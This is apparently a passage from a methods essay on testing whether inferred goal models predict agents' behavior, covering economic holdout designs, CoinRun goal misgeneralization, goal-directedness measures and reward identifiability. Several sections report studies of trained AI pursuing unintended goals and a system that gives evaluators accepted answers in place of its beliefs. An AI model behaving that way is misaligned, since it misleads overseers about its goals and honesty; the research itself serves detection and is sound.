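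It may seem impossible to learn the effect of a subsidy from families who never received one. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, explain the trick with a simple budget. A child has $T$ days to divide between school and paid work, spends $h$ of them at school and earns a wage $w$ on each of the others. With other income $I$ and a subsidy $s$ for each school day, the family can spend

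$$I + w(T-h) + sh = (I + sT) + (w-s)(T-h)$$

The right-hand side is the budget of a family that receives no subsidy but has a higher income and a lower child wage. Take a family with an income of 100 pesos a week and a child who could earn 10 pesos a day, five days a week. A subsidy of 3 pesos per school day gives it the same options as an income of 115 pesos and a child wage of 7. If the control villages include families like that, their behavior can be used to predict how the subsidized family will respond.

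A behavior predictor can use this equivalence too. If "subsidy" is one of its inputs, it can't learn the subsidy's effect from the control villages, where the value is always zero. But an analyst can instead train it to predict attendance from income and child wages, then enter 115 for income and 7 for the child wage. This second predictor is the better comparison for a goal model, because it uses economic theory only to translate the subsidy into those inputs, much as the cloned taxi model used a route-search algorithm to get distances.

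The translation assumes that families care only about how much they can spend and how long their children spend at school. If parents also took the payments as a sign that school matters, the forecast for the subsidized villages could fail even though the model fitted the control villages perfectly. Randomization would rule out differences between the families as the cause, but researchers still couldn't tell from the failure whether the model lacked a goal or misdescribed how parents plan.

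There is little evidence on whether goal models are better guides to such programs in new places. Liang cites a 2019 study by Gechter and colleagues on conditional cash transfers, which are payments that depend on actions such as sending children to school. In that study, structural models gave better policy recommendations in new contexts than black-box methods did. This supports using goal models to choose policies, although a better recommendation, like a robot's higher return, doesn't necessarily come with a lower log loss.

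### Is holding data out wasteful?

Schorfheide and Wolpin point out that an ideal Bayesian would never hold data out. Setting aside half of a trial discards information about which model is right. An ideal Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each model, updates it with every observation, and weights the models' forecasts by the updated probabilities. This weighted forecast has the lowest expected squared error, and any other forecast's expected squared error is higher by the square of its distance from the weighted one.

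Their defense of holding data out depends on how researchers behave. They imagine a policy maker who has run a trial with one level of subsidy and wants to forecast the effect of doubling it. The policy maker hires two modelers and rewards each for how well the reported model fits. A modeler who has all the data can change the model until it fits, then report the final version as if it had been planned from the start. Standard penalties for complexity don't solve this, because they apply to the final model and not to the search that led to it.

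In the example, each modeler's theory links the effect of the subsidy to the effect of some household characteristic, as the budget equation links it to income and wages. Dropping this link improves the fit, but the estimated effect of the subsidy is then almost exactly the difference between the treatment and control averages, which the policy maker already knew. The link was what let the modelers use the data to learn about other subsidies. A goal model that an analyst has repaired in this way is close to a behavior predictor.

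The policy maker can instead give the modelers only some of the outcomes, ask them for a probability distribution over the trial's estimated effect, and reward them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result. This reward is log loss with the sign reversed, and it makes honest reporting the best strategy. After choosing a model, the policy maker releases all the data so that the modelers can re-estimate its parameters, which recovers much of the information lost by withholding outcomes.

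In simulations with 500 treated and 500 control households, forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian ideal with a holdout than without one. The best design gave the modelers one whole group and held back the other, as in the Mexican study. Giving them a mixed half of both groups worked less well.

### Revising the goals against the same test

An analyst who keeps adding candidate goals can make the same mistake without being dishonest. Keane and colleagues write that economists normally build such models by finding where the model fits badly, adding parameters or changing its form, and fitting it again. This repeated checking invalidates the standard tests of fit. If the analyst also uses held-out data to revise the model in this way, those data gradually become training data.

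An analyst who tries enough new goals on the same test can hide a real predictive gap by chance. As a rough example, suppose a goal model's true predictive loss is 0.03 nats per choice higher than a behavior predictor's, and the test contains 1,000 independent choices. If the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across choices, the measured gap has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{1000} = 0.016$ nats. Now the analyst tries 20 new goals, none of which predicts any better than the old one. If their chance errors are independent, the luckiest will on average look better than it is by about 1.87 standard errors, or 0.03 nats. This erases the measured gap even though the true goal is still missing, and the gap would return on 1,000 fresh choices.

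Real revisions are usually similar to one another, which slows this process. But an analyst who designs a goal to remove the errors will finish it faster than one who tries goals at random.

With a shifted split, more observations may not help, because there may be only one shift. The planning model overestimated welfare use in Texas, and an analyst could correct for this by adding a stronger dislike of welfare there. This would lower the error whether Texans did dislike welfare more, the model had underestimated the effect of benefits, or it was wrong about how women plan. The overall rate of welfare use alone would not show which explanation was right, even with data on thousands more women from Texas.

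Liang describes the usual precaution in machine learning, which is to compare versions of a model on a validation set and keep the test set for the final evaluation. For policy forecasts, the final test has to contain a different change in the rules, not just different people. Keane and Wolpin proposed using the US welfare reforms of the mid-1990s, which introduced work requirements and time limits. No state in their training data had time limits, so the reforms would test whether women save their eligibility for later. They acknowledge that other things in the economy may have changed at the same time.

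## Trained networks whose intended goal fits only the training levels

Unlike economists, designers of AI systems choose the reward that a system learns from, but they can still mispredict its behavior if they treat that reward as its goal. Training only favors behavior that earns the reward in the training environments, and other goals may produce the same behavior there. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues one of those other goals.

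### A coin that always stood at the end

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the screen's pixels as its only input. They then moved the coin to random places the player could reach. The network kept avoiding the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

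The researchers distinguished two kinds of failure. If the player died or got stuck, the network lacked the skill. If the player missed the coin and reached the end, the network had the skill but not the intended goal. They also trained networks on games that put the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. Failures of the second kind became rarer as this percentage rose, and even 2% cut them to roughly a third, judging by the study's graph. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and varied the training differently, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. A network trained this way collected coins anywhere in the test levels.

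Counting coins can hide the failure, because a player running to the right seems to hit many of them by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that this small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may lead to goal misgeneralization when the training environments cannot distinguish two goals, a condition it calls *goal-environment ambiguity*. In one of its examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Two goals can produce the same verdicts on all the training code but different verdicts on code written to deceive.

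### What each model would score

The numbers here are only an illustration, because the CoinRun studies report how levels ended, not log losses. Suppose the network moves right at 95% of steps and left at the rest. The goal model "wants the coin" assigns 95% probability to the coin's direction, and "wants the end" assigns 95% to moving right. The behavior predictor is another neural network, trained on recordings of the first one in the original levels. It might learn either "go right" or "go toward the coin", since both fit the recordings equally well.

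| Steps scored (invented example) | "Wants the coin" | "Wants the end" | Predictor: "go right" | Predictor: "go toward the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coin moved, still ahead | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coin moved, now behind | 2.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.85 |

If "wants the coin" is the only candidate goal, the predictive gap is zero in the original levels. When the coin is behind the player, the gap is +2.65 if the behavior predictor learned "go right" and still zero if it learned "go toward the coin".

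The arithmetic is the same as for the agent that preferred the red object, but the predictor is now a neural network instead of a table. If its design is similar to the agent's and it is trained on the same levels, it may well share the agent's tendency to go right. The behavior predictor would then beat the goal model on the shifted split, the reverse of the result on new lotteries. That win would be harder to dismiss than one on familiar data, where a few small habits can produce a positive gap.

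### Which goal did the network learn?

"Wants the end" is itself ambiguous. Besides its policy, the network has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference, while the end of the level raised them sharply. They then let the player pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the player went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. An analyst who inferred the goal from the critic would have replaced "wants the coin" with "wants the wall" and still predicted the wrong action.

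One alternative is to use a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a decision tree as the policy in a small grid where, during training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. An analyst can read the tree to check whether any of its rules depend on where the goal is. The case study then confirms the diagnosis by moving the goal and the lava.

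Koch and colleagues found other goals that a designer might not think to list. One network learned to use keys to open chests in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Collecting keys had been a means to the reward, but the network now behaved as if keys were the goal.

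A later version of their paper scores goals against direct rules, using the method that Orseau and colleagues developed to tell agents from devices. The researchers constructed paths through a 20-by-20 grid to imitate different kinds of success and failure. The goal mixture includes every accessible square as a possible goal, as well as the current position of the intended goal. The rule mixture responds to whatever is directly in front of the agent, such as a wall or an empty square. The scores are minus the logarithm of the probability of a path, so lower is better:

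| Path | Goals | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| To the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Mostly random wandering from a new start | 72 | 69 |

The goal models predict much better than the rules on every path that leads somewhere, including the one that leads to the wrong place. They can explain that path only because the candidates include the intended goal's old position, not just its current one. On the wandering path, neither mixture does much better than guessing among four directions, which gives a score of about 69 over 50 steps. The comparison favors the goal models, though, because only they are given the agent's position.

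### Better than guessing

A goal model can also be compared with pure chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define the *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy $\pi$ with respect to a utility function $U$. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \left[\log \pi_{U,\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

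Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, so the last term is the log probability of the agent's action under a uniform guess. The model policy $\pi_{U,\beta}$ is the most random policy that achieves a given level of expected utility, and $\beta$ sets that level. At $\beta = 0$ the policy is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a policy that pursues $U$ perfectly. An agent that avoids what $U$ rewards has a negative $\beta$ and can also score highly.

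In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which makes the model also predict that the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The model's log loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a uniform guess, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG because the best $\beta$ halves.

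MEG is the predictive gap with its sign reversed and uniform guessing in place of the behavior predictor. Since $\beta = 0$ reproduces the uniform guess, the goal model can always at least tie. A gap measured against uniform guessing is therefore never positive, so it can't be used to detect when a behavior predictor would beat the goal model.

MEG can therefore be high even when the predictive gap is positive. If the mouse finds the cheese 98% of the time on the left and 62% on the right, MEG is still 0.19, but a table fitted to both rates beats the goal model by 0.12.

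### When another goal predicts much better

MacDermott and colleagues also measure MEG without fixing the utility function in advance, by searching for the one that predicts best. Comparing the result with the MEG of the designer's intended utility gives a different kind of warning that needs no behavior predictor.

They tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff that runs along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it a square toward the edge. Each step on a goal square earns 10 points, each step on the cliff costs 10, and every other step costs 1. The researchers made the goal region longer in stages and computed the best policy for each version. A small neural network represented the utility functions in the search. These are the scores, in nats over a whole episode:

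| Length of the goal region | MEG, given utility | MEG, best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a length of three, the utility found by the search scores twice as high as the given one. The difference is 16.8 nats, so on a geometric average the found utility makes the agent's sequence of actions about 20 million times as probable. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent consistently heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts this well. Under the given utility, many policies do well, and the model assigns equal probability to equally good actions.

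In the first row, the search does worse than the given utility. A perfect search over a set that contained the given utility would always do at least as well, so the researchers treat the search result as a lower bound.

A large difference suggests that the designer's goal omits something that shapes the behavior. In the moved-coin illustration, "wants the end" would beat "wants the coin" by 2.65 nats at every step where the coin is behind the player, but the two would still tie in the original levels.

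But what is left out need not be a goal. In CliffWorld, the agent's policy is the best for the given utility, so the designer's goal isn't wrong. The narrower utility only describes which of several good options the agent takes, and a planner model might do the same.

The difference was even larger in a separate CliffWorld experiment, where the agent followed the best policy but took a random action 10% of the time. The given utility scored 2.4 and the best one found scored 26.1. The planner model is probably the cause. It assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but this agent's random actions are as likely to move it toward the cliff as in any other direction. A flexible utility can compensate by making the cliff seem less bad.

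### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. They give several reasons:

- If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random.
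- A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Analysts can always divide a goal more finely.
- With two mice, what each one does depends on what it expects from the other, and the calculations quickly become intractable.
- Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance.

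The missing cheese is the easiest objection to answer. Without the cheese, MEG is zero for every behavior, but MacDermott and colleagues write that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent. An analyst can put the cheese back and test again. The result on raw weights is also weak evidence about whether goals help to predict actions.

The point about dividing goals is more serious, but it affects prediction only if the finer goals lead to different actions. "Wants this piece" and "wants any cheese" have the same log loss until someone swaps the cheese, so the analyst should report a tie. The second mouse is a real difficulty for goal models. An analyst can include its past movements in the description of the situation, but the predictions may fail if that mouse changes strategy.

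Much of the critique still holds after these replies. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on which variables the analyst considers. If utility can depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, even if it achieves nothing. If the analyst leaves out the variable the agent's goal depends on, the score can be far too low. The predictive gap depends on the candidate set in the same way.

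Still, two analysts who agree on the models, the inputs and the held-out data will calculate the same gap, whatever they believe about the agent's mind. They can use that gap to compare predictions, but not to establish what the agent "really" wants. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

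### Goals inferred from trained agents

If an agent's goals existed only in an observer's interpretation, we would have little reason to expect goals inferred from some of its choices to predict its others. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small neural networks that learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some of the networks were then trained on a second object. After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and included a color and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

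For 108 of the agents, they gave every object a score and assumed that an agent chooses object A over object B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. These agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so their choices between objects could have been inconsistent.

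The designer's latest goal would have been a poor guide to the networks' choices. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did, but in one experiment by Koch and colleagues, a network trained on a yellow gem nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem. An analyst therefore can't assume that the same feature matters most in every network.

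Brown and Young also predicted preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method represents an agent by ten hidden values and simulates how training would change them. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in the larger dataset. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. They compared the method with simpler or altered versions and with uniform guessing, but not with a behavior predictor trained on the same choices. The results show that inferred preferences carry over to new pairs and new training histories, but not that they predict better than a behavior predictor would.

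### An analogy from language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores possible responses to a prompt. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to build one from the same language model and the same human or artificial preference data. The comparison is only an analogy for the predictive gap, because both versions predict which of two responses is preferred, not what an agent will do.

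An *explicit* reward model adds a small layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. An *implicit* one uses the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ depends on how much this training has raised the response's probability from its value under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid also derives a reward from action probabilities.

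The table shows how often each version ranked the preferred response higher, averaged over six language models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | A different set of math problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
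| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the explicit version wins on familiar data and loses on a new subject, the reverse of the pattern in the lottery experiments. After training on math, it ties on familiar data and wins by a wide margin on different math problems. So the result depends on what changed between training and testing. In the last row, both versions are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

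Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit version's weakness to its dependence on particular words. Training it to prefer one response can lower the reward it gives another with the same meaning but different wording. In a controlled test, both versions learned perfectly to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit version stayed at 100% accuracy and the implicit one fell to about 2%. It is still unclear why the implicit version did better on math and code after chat training.

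Another of their experiments shows why rankings are a poor substitute for predicted actions. The task was to find a route through a network that visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit version ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test cases, but the same language model could not generate any correct routes.

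## Which held-out tests can reveal a missing goal

Whether a missing goal is visible can depend on which held-out data is used. Even on a shifted split, the behavior predictor's own errors can hide it, as in the rooms with red on the right.

The table lists the most likely causes of each result. In the first four rows, both models are trained on data from the old environment. In the last row, the behavior predictor is a *reference predictor*, which the analyst trains on part of the data from the new environment.

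| Held-out data | Positive gap | Gap near zero | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps or whole trajectories | Missing goal, wrong planner model or poorly estimated goal | Both models are right, or a wrong goal fits the familiar situations | Predictor overfitted, or can't use its inputs as well as a planner can |
| New starts or destinations | The same, or a learned goal tied to familiar places | Both models transfer, or both are wrong in the same way | Predictor transfers poorly |
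| New layouts, dynamics or rules | Missing goal, wrong choice among the candidates or wrong planner model | Both models are right, or both are wrong in the same way | Predictor transfers worse than the goal model, which may also be wrong |
| New agents in the same situations | Usually the same fault as with the old agents | Both models learned the same average behavior | Predictor overfitted to the old agents |
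| New layouts, dynamics or rules, with a reference predictor | Missing goal, wrong choice among the candidates or wrong planner model | Goal model is right, or rival goals predict the same actions there | Reference predictor had too little data |

Testing on new agents is the least useful way to find a missing goal. When only the people change, as with the lotteries shared across 30 countries, a goal model and a predictor that learned the same average answers make the same errors. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* uses new agents for what they test better, which is overfitting, since a model that has memorized particular agents' paths should do much worse on agents it hasn't seen. Toyer and colleagues use small nudges for a similar purpose, treating failure after them as a sign of severe overfitting, for instance to a memorized sequence of actions.

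### A test in seven steps

To look for a missing goal, an analyst can combine several precautions:

1. Keep the agents and change their situations.
2. Choose changes after which rival goals predict different actions.
3. Fit the goal model on data from the old environment only.
4. Train a reference predictor on part of the new data, and compare the two models on the rest.
5. Refit the goal model on the new data and see whether the inferred goal changes.
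6. Run the same procedure on a control agent with a known goal.
7. Repeat the test in many environments and report intervals.

Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but none of the studies covered so far combines them all.

Keeping the same agents prevents a difference between people from being mistaken for a missing goal. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests doing this by following a single expert whose environment changes over time. The third step matters because an analyst can fit a flexible reward to almost any new behavior.

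### Making rival goals disagree

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. The agent may want only x, or it may also want another square, y, somewhat less, and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Both goals fit its behavior equally well.

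The experimenter then moves the walls. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that it does value y. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If each step of delay lowers the value of a reward by 20%, as in the paper's experiments, this choice means y must be worth at least $0.8^{7}$, or about 21%, of x.

An experimenter with complete control over the dynamics can measure every state's reward in few environments. Amin and Singh first pair up the states, let the agent choose from every pair in a single environment, and keep the chosen states for the next round. For 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and another seven find the worst. They then let the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, halving the range of possible odds each round. Seven more rounds place every reward within 1%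 of the total range, so about 21 environments are enough. The method assumes that the agent never makes mistakes and that reward depends only on the state.

Most experimenters can only make changes like moving a maze's walls. For them, Amin and Singh propose choosing the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining possible rewards, whatever the agent does, and then choosing the next maze the same way. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards from 0 to 10, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best method that used a single maze.

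A test can also vary the discount factor instead of the layout. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that for a noisy planner model like the maximum-entropy one, behavior under two different discount factors can identify the reward up to a constant. In a game, an experimenter could approximate a different discount factor by changing the chance that the game ends after each move.

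Data from broken instruments can also distinguish between goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from station reports. While the wind gauge works, a system that aims to repeat the reports gives the same answers as one that aims to describe the weather. If the gauge jams at zero and the system knows this, the first will answer "no wind", while the second will estimate the wind from the other measurements.

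The agent must also be able to affect whether the goal is met. If the mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example can't reach the cheese, the test can't reveal whether the mouse wants it.

Sometimes the old environment already contains moments that can reveal a missing goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* includes a check at the moment when a simulated pedestrian passes closest to a place it doesn't much like. A model that merely favors nearby places will pick that place over the true destination. An analyst who can't run experiments could score such moments separately.

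### What a reference predictor adds

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, explains the reasoning behind reference predictors with photographs of wheat. A model that learned to find wheat heads in European fields may do badly in North America because the fields look different, or because wheat grows more densely in some regions and is harder for any model to pick out. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a second model on a mixture that included North American images and tested both models on the same held-out North American images. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the region's unfamiliarity lowered the first model's score by about 14 points.

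The comparison can also rule out a shift as the cause of a high loss. *WILDS* used New York police records to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by officers was carrying a weapon. The predictions were much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the worst-predicted groups didn't reduce the differences, so the paper attributes them to noisier data. Similarly, if a goal model and a well-trained reference predictor both have a high loss in a new environment, the behavior there may be hard to predict from the recorded inputs.

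The agent that goes to the red object 90% of the time makes a simpler example. In every training room, red was on the left. The analyst now trains a reference predictor on many visits to new rooms and scores all the models on further visits:

| New rooms | "Wants red" | "Wants the left end" | Reference predictor | Gap for red | Gap for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
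| Red on the right | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.325 | 0 | 1.758 |

With red on the right, the wrong goal's gap was 1.390 when the old behavior predictor predicted 50/50 and zero when it kept predicting left. The reference predictor removes this dependence and gives the full gap of 1.758. With red on the left, both goals predict the same actions, so even the reference predictor can't tell them apart. Retraining the predictor therefore doesn't remove the need to test in rooms where the two goals predict different actions.

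In the earlier decomposition, the reference predictor has no extrapolation error, so the gap is the goal model's error minus the reference predictor's sampling error. An imperfect reference predictor can therefore only make the expected gap too small. A clearly positive gap is evidence of a fault in the goal model, but a gap near zero may only mean that the reference predictor had too little data.

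### Does the inferred goal change?

A positive gap to the reference predictor can occur because the candidate set lacks a goal, or because it contains the goal but the old data didn't make that goal stand out. Refitting the goal model on the training part of the new data helps to tell these two cases apart.

| After refitting on the new data | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap stays large | The true goal is missing or the planner model is wrong |
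| The gap closes and the goal stays the same | The old data gave a poor estimate of the goal's weights or the error rate |
| The gap closes with a different goal that also fits the old data | The old data couldn't separate two candidates |
| The gap closes with a different goal that doesn't fit the old data | The true goal is missing, the planner model is wrong or the agent has changed |

Refitting can close the gap completely even when a goal is missing. Suppose the analyst's only candidates are "wants the left end" and "wants the right end", and "wants red" is missing. The first fits the old rooms and the second fits the new ones, each with a loss of 0.325, so refitting leaves no gap. The analyst should therefore also look for a single goal that fits both environments. Over an equal mixture of old and new rooms, either candidate has an average loss of 1.204, which is a gap of 0.879 from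 0.325.

Letting the error rate vary weakens this signal but doesn't remove it. With either candidate, the analyst then minimizes the loss by assuming that the agent errs half the time, which gives a loss of 0.693 and a gap of 0.368. The estimated error rate of 50% is also a warning, because the agent's error rate is only 10% when each environment is considered separately.

### How large a gap do habits produce?

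Even the correct goal model had a gap of 0.040 when the agent's error rate varied between rooms. An analyst who measured a gap of 0.05 for an agent with an unknown goal would need to know this before concluding that the model was missing a goal.

Researchers can compare the agent under study with a *control agent*, which has a known goal and acts in the same environments. The control agent should have similar habits and planning errors. Researchers can program one by giving a planner a stated reward and adding the habits they suspect the studied agent has. With people, they could pay participants to reach a particular object, then study what the same participants do without that instruction.

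A trained network is a less reliable control than it seems, because earlier training can leave it with preferences, as happened in Brown and Young's networks.

When the goals are known, the planner model can also be learned instead of assumed. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses demonstrations to learn a separate policy for each candidate goal. The demonstrations may be far from optimal, so the policies can reproduce a person's systematic biases. The method then picks the goal whose policy gives the observed actions the highest score. This should reduce false alarms from habits, but policies learned in one environment may extrapolate as badly as other cloned policies, so the demonstrations would have to cover the kinds of situations used in the test.

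The analyst can also check that the test can find a missing goal by deleting the control agent's true goal from the candidate set and running everything again. If the gap hardly changes, the chosen situations are not informative enough. This check would have exposed the problem in the driving study by Swamy and colleagues, where a driver that disliked having a car in its blind spot behaved almost exactly like the original driver.

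Finally, the number of environments matters more than the number of choices. Suppose an analyst tests an agent in 20 environments, with 500 choices in each, and finds an average gap of 0.10. If the gap varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the average is $0.20/\sqrt{20} = 0.045$, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. Treating all 10,000 choices as independent would make the interval much too narrow and overstate confidence about new environments. Andrews and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating a whole subject pool as one observation when they forecast transfer errors.

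### Searching for a goal nobody has thought of

The second step can work without knowing the missing goal in advance if the tests are varied enough. If an analyst who has never considered color swaps the two objects at random, red will be on the right in about half the rooms, and "wants the left end" will fail in those rooms. Amin and Singh's method similarly needs a list of states but no list of goals.

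Once a fault appears, the reference predictor can help find its cause by showing which of the goal model's errors were avoidable. Agrawal and colleagues give an example of why this is better than looking at the largest errors. In one Moral Machine dilemma, more than 99% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. Both the goal model and the reference predictor, a neural network, predicted the opposite, so the researchers suspected noise in the data. When they compared the two models instead, they found three subtler effects, which they confirmed in new preregistered experiments.

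*Automated scientific minimization of regret* uses a language model for most of this work. In its case study, people used ratings from four experts of differing reliability to judge which of two products was better. The program collected the choices for which the current model's log loss exceeded Centaur's by at least 0.05, and a language model rewrote the current model's code to handle them. After five rounds, the models averaged 80.7 and the best scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, on an index where lower is better.

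The revised models often gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. That weighting describes how people combine evidence, not what they want, so it belongs in the planner model. This kind of search finds changes that improve the predictions, so the analyst still has to work out whether each change represents a new goal and test it in new environments.

Even a varied search can miss some goals because they change the system's behavior only where the analyst can't check the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares a system that reports what it believes with one that gives the answers its human evaluators would accept. The two behave identically wherever the evaluators are right. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee producing the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem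 concerns training, but a held-out test has a similar weakness if the same evaluators decide which answers are true.

Better instruments can help by letting evaluators test a system against facts they previously couldn't observe. Astronomers, for example, had inferred Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. But evaluators will probably never be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

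### When any reward fits

A deeper objection is that a goal model can explain every possible result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

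It seems natural to reject such a planner as contrived and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that this doesn't help. Three of the simplest explanations are useless:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed actions anyway.
- The person gets a reward for exactly the actions they take, and the planner always picks the highest immediate reward.
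- The person gets a penalty for exactly those actions, and the planner always picks the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of human goals and biases is probably more complicated than any of these. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. Even if an analyst finds the right account, reversing both its reward and its planner gives another that is about as simple and predicts the same behavior.

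In the red-object example, "wants red and usually succeeds" and "wants to avoid red and usually fails" have the same log loss in every room, so no held-out data can separate them. The difference hardly matters for prediction alone, but it is very important for helping the agent, because an assistant that accepted the second explanation would keep the agent away from red.

The best reply is to fix the planner model, which describes how the agent turns goals into actions, before the test. Assuming that the agent usually acts for its goals rules out the explanation that it has the opposite goals and acts against them. Limiting how its error rate may vary rules out many other explanations. A new environment then adds information. A goal model with a separate reward for each action in each training room fits the behavior in those rooms perfectly, but it assigns no rewards in rooms the agent hasn't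 entered. The analyst could still add those rewards after seeing the agent's behavior there, so the goal model has to make its predictions first.

But this reply depends on assumptions that can't be derived from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree in their judgments of one another's wishes and mistakes, and infer that people share such assumptions. Tests on control agents with known goals can show whether a planner model works for those agents, but applying it to another agent still requires assuming that this agent plans similarly.

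Beliefs create a similar problem even for an agent that plans perfectly. In an example by Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI knows exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. Treatment A scores 0.4 on average and treatment B scores 0.6, so the AI chooses B. For patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, its choice depends on its internal model. One model that fits all the old data implies scores of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the AI would choose B again. Another that fits the same data implies 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so it would switch to A.

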